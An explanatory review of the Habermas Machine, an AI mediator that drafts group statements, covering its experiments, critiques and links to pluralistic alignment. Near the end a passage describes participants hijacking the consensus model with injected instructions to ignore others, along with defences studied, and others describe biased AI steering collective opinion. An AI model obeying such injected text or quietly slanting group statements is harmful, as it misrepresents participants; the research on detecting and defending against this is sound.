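Suppose the minority's opinions average 0.2 on the scale and the majority's average 0.8. A group statement at 0.65 gives the minority a weight, w, of 0.25, while a statement at 0.5 gives both sides equal weight.

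Minorities made up 29% of a group on average. Their views had a weight of 0.29 in the first statements, in proportion to their numbers, and 0.36 in the revised ones. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the first statement appeals to the majority, the minority objects, and the revision moves towards the minority's view.

Participants' own opinions, however, more often moved towards the majority. The majority grew in 29–32% of rounds and the minority in 20–26%, so a minority can gain influence over the wording of the group's statement while losing supporters. The researchers found no link between how many majority-leaning statements a group saw and how far its members moved towards the majority.

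The measure captures only how far a text leans towards yes or no, so a statement could move towards the minority's side and still leave out the minority's most important reason. It is also a rough measure of leaning, accounting for about 41% of the variation in people's self-reported positions. In a later paper, the team calls it imperfect because common ground often involves a new way of framing the issue, which a mixture of the original opinions can't represent.

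The higher weight for minorities also seems to conflict with the remark by Jarrett and colleagues that the mediator "disregards outlier critiques". In their test of digital representatives, replacing one critique with the weakest model's version lowered an AI judge's score for the revised statement by 13 percentage points, while replacing all of them lowered it by 30. This is not strong evidence that the mediator disregards outliers, since one critique out of three to five should matter less than the full set even if the mediator weighs them equally.

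Both findings can hold, because a minority critique need not be an outlier. If two people out of five object for the same reason, they are in the minority, but neither critique is an outlier. An artificial critique that misses the point is an outlier whichever side it takes. The average weight of 0.36 also combines groups with one dissenter and groups with two, so it doesn't show whether the machine responded well to pairs but poorly to lone dissenters, who most need a mediator's help.

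People may not feel heard even when their views are included. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of three seniors and one junior. When an AI paraphrased the junior's private messages for the group, juniors participated more but felt less safe and less satisfied. The seniors discounted messages they saw as coming from a machine, which left the juniors feeling ignored. An AI that posted its own counterarguments worked better because it made the juniors feel less alone in disagreeing. These groups talked openly among themselves, whereas users of the Habermas Machine never see who disagrees with whom.

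### The virtual citizens' assembly

People who sign up for online studies may not resemble the public, so for their last experiment Tessler and colleagues had the Sortition Foundation, a non-profit that helps run citizens' assemblies, recruit 200 people who matched the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The participants met online for an hour a week over three weeks and discussed nine questions in small groups. They heard no expert testimony, which a citizens' assembly would normally include.

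The participants endorsed the group statements about as strongly as earlier cohorts had, and group agreement rose again. This is reassuring because too few people over 65 had contributed to the machine's training data.

Since every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could also see whether separate groups moved in the same direction. They found evidence of this on five questions:

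| Position | Agreed before | Agreed after |
|---|---|---|
| Try to reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

The evidence was strong for prisons and asylum and marginal for the other three. The analysis was exploratory and tested nine questions, so one marginal result could plausibly be due to chance. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but the change in ratings was not statistically significant. Views on Brexit did not change. *The Peacemaking Machine* (The GovLab, 2025) reports that Tessler, speaking at a 2025 event, called the shifts in opinion small but significant and said that deeply entrenched issues were largely unaffected.

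Four of the five shifts were towards positions usually associated with the British left, so the language model could have had a political slant and passed it on. To test this, the researchers counted how often each group's statements leaned further towards "agree" than the group's median opinion. They then checked whether groups with more such statements moved further towards agreeing.

Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link, but the estimate was positive, at 0.11 with a standard error of 0.07. Plausible values run from slightly below zero to about 0.25, so the data are compatible with either no effect or a real one. The test used the same embedding scale as the minority analysis. It could miss a slant that did not show up as a lean towards yes or no, such as giving one side's arguments in their most persuasive form. Tessler and colleagues argue that bias did not drive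 the shifts, but their result is better described as a failure to detect bias than as evidence that there was none.

### Larger groups and real decisions

The experiments used groups of up to five. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the method could in theory serve hundreds of people, since newer models can take in a thousand opinions at once, but those models may not represent all the opinions well. In *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), language models summarised 1,000 opinions on each of two questions, about tariffs and about how AI changes people's lives. Every model's summaries represented people who considered themselves in the minority less well than everyone else. The models only wrote summaries, so the test does not show whether a simulated election would have helped.

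The Habermas Machine's developers propose working in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the machine could write a statement for each table, then a shared statement for every ten tables, and so on until one statement remained. People could inspect the result at each stage. But a view held by one person at each table, and so by a tenth of the residents, might disappear from all 100 statements in the first stage, leaving no trace of it for later stages. The developers acknowledge that the approach still needs testing in real settings.

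The closest evidence from real settings comes from other systems. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (Konya, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025) reports on a project with more than 100 Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders from April to July 2024. The project combined language models with online dialogues and a ranking method that favours statements with support on both sides. At least 84% of participants on each side agreed with the final statements, which included joint demands to world leaders. This is an impressive figure in wartime, though peacebuilders are more likely to find common ground than Israelis and Palestinians in general.

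Two British projects tried AI and other digital tools in local government. In one of them, in Kirklees, small groups of residents used AI assistants with local knowledge to develop ideas for climate policy. Council officers and a researcher judged the results without knowing which group had produced them. According to the University of Leeds' *Report for Kirklees Council* (2026), the assistants improved the quality of the results by about 37% on average, but they could disrupt conversation, and the groups still needed human facilitators.

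In Camden, more than 1,200 residents answered a question about adult social care, and 41 of them then took part in three online sessions. Some discussions had a trained facilitator, while in others the residents largely ran the discussion themselves and the software prompted people who had not spoken. The think tank Demos reports in *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* that 83–93% of participants felt they had chances to contribute in the sessions without a facilitator. There were still long silences, especially from quieter people, and Demos had not yet decided whether groups could do without a human facilitator.

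## Whether AI mediation serves democracy and people who disagree

Philosophers and political scientists have criticised the Habermas Machine more for its aims than for how its developers tested it. The developers answered some of these objections in the *Science* paper and others in a later essay, *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* Jarrett was not one of the essay's eleven authors, though six of his co-authors on the *Science* paper were. Many of the essay's replies are untested proposals.

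### People who never meet

Henrik Skaug Sætra, who researches the ethics of technology, doubts that the process counts as deliberation. In *Computation and Deliberation* (2024), an essay for Communications of the ACM, Sætra imagines citizens in isolated pods who make policy by interacting only with the machine. They would avoid the friction of live argument, which Sætra considers useful because disagreement and emotion help people understand what others value. Sætra also objects that the researchers measured whether participants agreed with statements, but not whether they came to trust or respect one another.

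Lazar and Manuali (2024), in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*, add that seeing a dispute from an opponent's side and changing your mind as a result is valuable in itself. They also suspect that people are more willing to make concessions when they meet in person.

The developers concede much of this. According to The GovLab, Tessler called the approach "minimally deliberative" at a 2025 event and suggested combining it with traditional discussion. The essay replies that the importance of personal contact depends on the purpose. Trust may be a priority when people are trying to resolve a conflict, but less so when they only need to agree on the text of a document. Meetings also exclude almost everyone a decision affects. *AI and Democratic Publics* calls even a well-chosen citizens' assembly a "lossy" representation of the public, so a method that includes many more people might be worth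 some loss of contact. In surveys after the experiments, participants usually felt they had influenced the outcome and often reported learning about other viewpoints.

The machine does pass reasons between people, since one person's objection can change the text that everyone else reads, and participants preferred statements that drew on critiques. But nobody has to defend a view to the person it affects, or hear that person's answer. It is still unknown whether users end up thinking better of their opponents, though a few extra survey questions before and after a session could help to find out. *Agora* (2026) describes a different approach, in which people practise finding consensus with AI personas instead of having an AI write it for them.

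### Predicted votes

Lazar and Manuali also worry about the people who lose. After a majority vote, the losers can see how the count went, which gives them a reason to accept the result. When a language model combines people's opinions, nobody can inspect how it did so or rule out a hidden bias, and a second run might produce a different answer.

This objection applies more to a chatbot asked to write a consensus than to the Habermas Machine, which counts votes by a published rule. Participants rank the final candidates themselves, and anyone with their ballots could repeat the count. The simulated elections are harder to defend. If the machine offers a group four statements, each the winner among 16 drafts, it has already used predicted votes to eliminate 60 other drafts that no participant saw. Someone in the minority can't tell whether one of those drafts would have suited them better,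 or whether the reward model misjudged what they wanted.

These misjudgements may affect some people more than others. The essay compares a poor prediction to a confusing ballot, and warns that a model may misjudge people who write non-standard English or struggle to express their views. It proposes letting participants see and correct the predictions, and having the machine ask them questions when its predictions are uncertain.

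The option to correct a prediction protects only people who use it, and evidence from a related system suggests that few may do so. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026, with Bakker as a co-author) reports on a public website where AI agents deliberate on behalf of absent users. An agent interviews its user, stores a description of their views, and then writes opinions and ranks statements for them. Users can edit all of this, and a weekly email points them to the action that seems most likely to misrepresent them. Of the 91 users whose agents had submitted an opinion through the site's own service, only 8 had ever revised one. Some of the others may have been satisfied, and people in a 15-minute session would probably pay more attention.

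The users had some reason to check. When agents worked only from stored descriptions, their opinions on a topic had an average similarity of 0.745, where 1 is the maximum. When agents first interviewed their users about the topic, the average was 0.649, though this came from only 33 opinions. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same phrase. Low and colleagues suggest that the model's default view may have been replacing the information agents had about their users. Lazar and Manuali had similarly doubted that digital representatives would be as varied in their thinking as the people they represent. Jarrett and colleagues, however, had intended their representatives only for simulation.

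A person can check a group's statement against five opinions, but not easily against 1,000. The essay treats this as a problem of scalable oversight, AI safety researchers' term for supervising AI on work that people can't easily evaluate. One of its suggestions is to have other AI models point out flaws, which has helped people find more errors in summaries. Another is to divide the work into parts small enough to check, which is the idea behind combining 100 tables of ten in stages. That plan would produce 111 statements, each based on ten texts, so one person could check any of them and a team of volunteers could check them all. Nobody has yet tried this with the Habermas Machine.

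### Whether agreement is the right aim

The political theorist Chantal Mouffe argued in her 1999 essay *Deliberative Democracy or Agonistic Pluralism* that conflict is a permanent part of politics and that every consensus excludes someone. On this view, called agonism, democracy should let conflict continue but turn enemies into adversaries who accept each other's right to fight for their positions. A mediator that seeks agreement might treat a real conflict of interest, such as one between landlords and tenants over rent, as if better wording could resolve it.

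Habermas may not have shared the machine's aim either. *AI system named "Habermas Machine"* (2024), a blog post, disputes Tessler and colleagues' claim that Habermas expected agreement to emerge in the public sphere under ideal conditions. According to the post, Habermas thought that many political conflicts would need a compromise or a majority vote, and that political agreements come from institutions such as parliaments. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Volpe that Habermas did not think deliberation should be organised around reaching consensus. If this reading of Habermas is correct, a group statement should inform a political decision but not replace it.

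The developers reply that people can endorse a statement without holding the same view. Tessler and colleagues suggest that participants may accept the statement as the fair outcome of a "settled disagreement". The essay defines common ground as what people accept for the purposes of a conversation, whether or not they deeply believe it. A group might agree on one point, record that it disagrees on another, and take up the second in its next discussion.

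This argument is a better defence of what such a machine could do than of the one the team built. The training favoured statements that people agreed with and rated highly, and did not specifically reward an accurate account of their disagreement. A draft that sets out the dispute is selected only if it ranks above drafts that play it down.

Lazar and Manuali raise the related worry that statements may win approval because they are vague enough to hide disagreement. The evidence from small groups is fairly reassuring: outside raters found the machine's statements more informative than those of the amateur mediators, and Dong and colleagues found that more ambiguous statements received weaker support. For large groups, the developers warn that maximising endorsement might produce short, bland text.

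Low and colleagues looked for this problem by comparing ten ways of writing a consensus statement, using ten discussions from their website. Two language models, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, compared each statement with one from a simple prompt and chose which better represented each participant. They also rated how easily a policymaker could act on each statement, from 1 (pure principle) to 5 (a drafted policy).

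| Method | Wins against the simple prompt (GPT / Claude) | Ease of acting on it (GPT / Claude) |
|---|---|---|
| Agents write and rank statements, and a Schulze vote picks the winner | 62% / 93% | 2.2 / 1.5 |
| One prompt that asks for specifics | 26% / 87% | 3.9 / 2.9 |
| Simple prompt | 50% / 50% | 1.8 / 1.4 |

The researchers conclude that designers must trade representativeness against usefulness to policymakers, but the estimated loss of representativeness depends on which model judges the statements. With GPT as the judge, statements from the prompt that asks for specifics score far lower on representativeness than the winners of the agents' vote. With Claude as the judge, they score only slightly lower than those winners, and much higher than statements from the simple prompt. No people rated the statements, so it is still unclear how much representativeness is lost by being specific.

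An experiment with people, reported in *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026), also found a loss of detail. In one condition, groups that included AI agents settled on more abstract and less informative expressions. However, the groups were developing shared expressions, not resolving a political disagreement.

### False claims and strategic opinions

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. Tessler and colleagues accept that ill-informed opinions may lead to an ill-informed group statement, but say that other democratic processes share this weakness. Caucus mediation arguably makes the weakness worse. In a meeting, someone can challenge a false claim about the cost of a policy as soon as they hear it. Users of the machine never see one another's opinions, so they encounter the claim only if a group statement repeats it, and even then they can't tell who made it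 or why.

Citizens' assemblies deal with this by hearing from experts. The essay suggests an AI adviser that draws on balanced, vetted material, or a system that lets participants add context to each other's factual claims. Either could help, but whoever selects the material would gain influence over the result. The essay warns that improving the quality of a discussion could turn into "cooking the books".

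Participants might also misstate their views on purpose. Someone who wants a small tax rise could demand an enormous one, hoping to pull the compromise closer to what they want. The Schulze method offers some protection because it resists strategic voting. But the exaggerated opinion also goes to the model that writes the drafts, and no voting rule limits how much one person can influence that model. The essay acknowledges that the machine assumes people are sincere, and that they might learn to manipulate it through repeated use. The experiments were a weak test of this risk because participants had little to gain from manipulating the machine.

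Participants can also attack the model more directly by writing opinions designed to hijack it, for example with instructions to ignore everyone else. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026) examines such attacks on off-the-shelf models that write consensus statements. Strategic text can skew the results, but a combination of attack detection, structured summaries of opinions and further training substantially reduces the effect.

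### From experiments to politics

The philosophers Lazar and Manuali compare the participants in studies of this kind to a jury. The participants calmly discuss questions that mostly do not affect them directly, without pressure from political parties. Lazar and Manuali suspect that almost any democratic method would look good under such conditions. In a real contest, people would soon learn which side a proposal favoured and judge it on that basis.

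Some of the Habermas Machine's questions were less remote. A rise in the minimum wage would affect some participants directly, and asylum is a bitterly contested subject in Britain. But the group statements had no practical effect, so nobody had to accept a real loss. Views on Brexit, on which many people had taken sides years earlier, did not change, as Lazar and Manuali's argument would predict.

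The political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Rocío Titiunik discussed the study, along with two others on how individuals think about politics, in *Public opinion alone won't save democracy* (2024), published in the same issue of *Science*. Ball, in *Critical mass*, quotes their argument that protecting democracy requires equal attention to institutions, electoral rules and the behaviour of elites. Even with a perfect mediator, a group statement could not make a government act, however many people endorsed it. The essay likewise presents the machine's statements as proposals that people may revise or reject.

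If such statements did begin to influence governments, control of the machine would become valuable. Whoever runs it can choose the questions, the training data, the model's instructions and the voting rule. Users would have trouble noticing a slant because they know each other's views only through the machine. Sætra adds that people who think an AI is neutral may examine its statements less critically.

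*AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models what happens when a biased AI alters the messages people exchange. In the model, the bias grows as people form opinions from the altered messages and pass them on. The Habermas Machine's two rounds leave little time for this, but a version that combined statements in several stages might give a bias more chances to build up. Publishing the code and data helps outsiders look for problems, though users must still trust that the operator is running the published version. The essay raises the question of who should be responsible for training and running such a system, but does not answer it.

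Lazar and Manuali would keep language models out of formal democratic decisions and use them to improve informal public discussion. The essay also considers online discussion a clear use for AI mediation, and suggests school boards and neighbourhood associations as practical places to start. More speculatively, it mentions negotiations over legislation and international rules. The two sides agree that such tools could inform public debate, and disagree mainly about how closely the tools should be involved in decisions.

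### Pluralistic alignment

Developers of AI assistants also have to serve people who disagree. Pluralistic alignment is the aim of making AI systems serve people with different values, instead of one average user. A common training method works against this aim because it fits a single reward model to many people's choices between answers.

Suppose 60% of people prefer a blunt answer and 40% prefer a gentle one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between the two scores is:

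r(blunt) − r(gentle) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

An assistant trained only to maximise this score would give everyone the blunt answer. The score is the same whether everyone slightly prefers bluntness or two groups want opposite things.

The Habermas Machine keeps these groups' preferences separate for longer. Its reward model predicts each person's preferences individually, and a stated rule then combines the predictions. Designers could change the rule to give minorities more weight without retraining either language model, and critics could see exactly what had changed. Keeping preferences separate is probably the machine's most useful idea for pluralistic alignment, because it makes explicit whose preferences count.

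The machine still returns only one text for each group. If people want different styles of answer, it would search for a style that everyone can tolerate, even though an assistant could give each person the style they prefer. The machine also does not change how a general-purpose assistant behaves towards anyone.

Generative social choice, a method developed by Fish and colleagues, produces a set of statements that represents the whole group. As Lazar and Manuali describe it, participants give their opinions, and GPT-4 proposes new statements and predicts how much each person would like them. The method then aims for proportional representation. If 100 people are to receive five statements, any group of 20 is large enough to deserve one. If some possible statement would satisfy all 20, the final set must not leave them unrepresented.

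Under this rule, a like-minded 20% of participants can get a statement into the set even if they would lose every majority vote. In one test, 84% of participants said the statement assigned to them captured their view on abortion policy "excellently" or "exceptionally". Like the Habermas Machine, the method depends on predicted preferences. A group that needs a single policy must still choose it some other way.

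Collective Constitutional AI, which Huang, Siddarth and colleagues described in 2024, uses public input to write the principles for training a language model. Unlike the other two methods, it directly changes how an assistant behaves. Even Lazar and Manuali see little harm in using language models to help the public design chatbots, where the stakes are lower than in government.

Developers could combine the approaches by having groups use the Habermas Machine to draft principles for an assistant. Those principles would need to be specific enough to guide the assistant in difficult cases. For example, almost everyone might endorse the principle that an assistant should "respect different views", but that would not settle whether the assistant should correct a user's false claim about vaccines.
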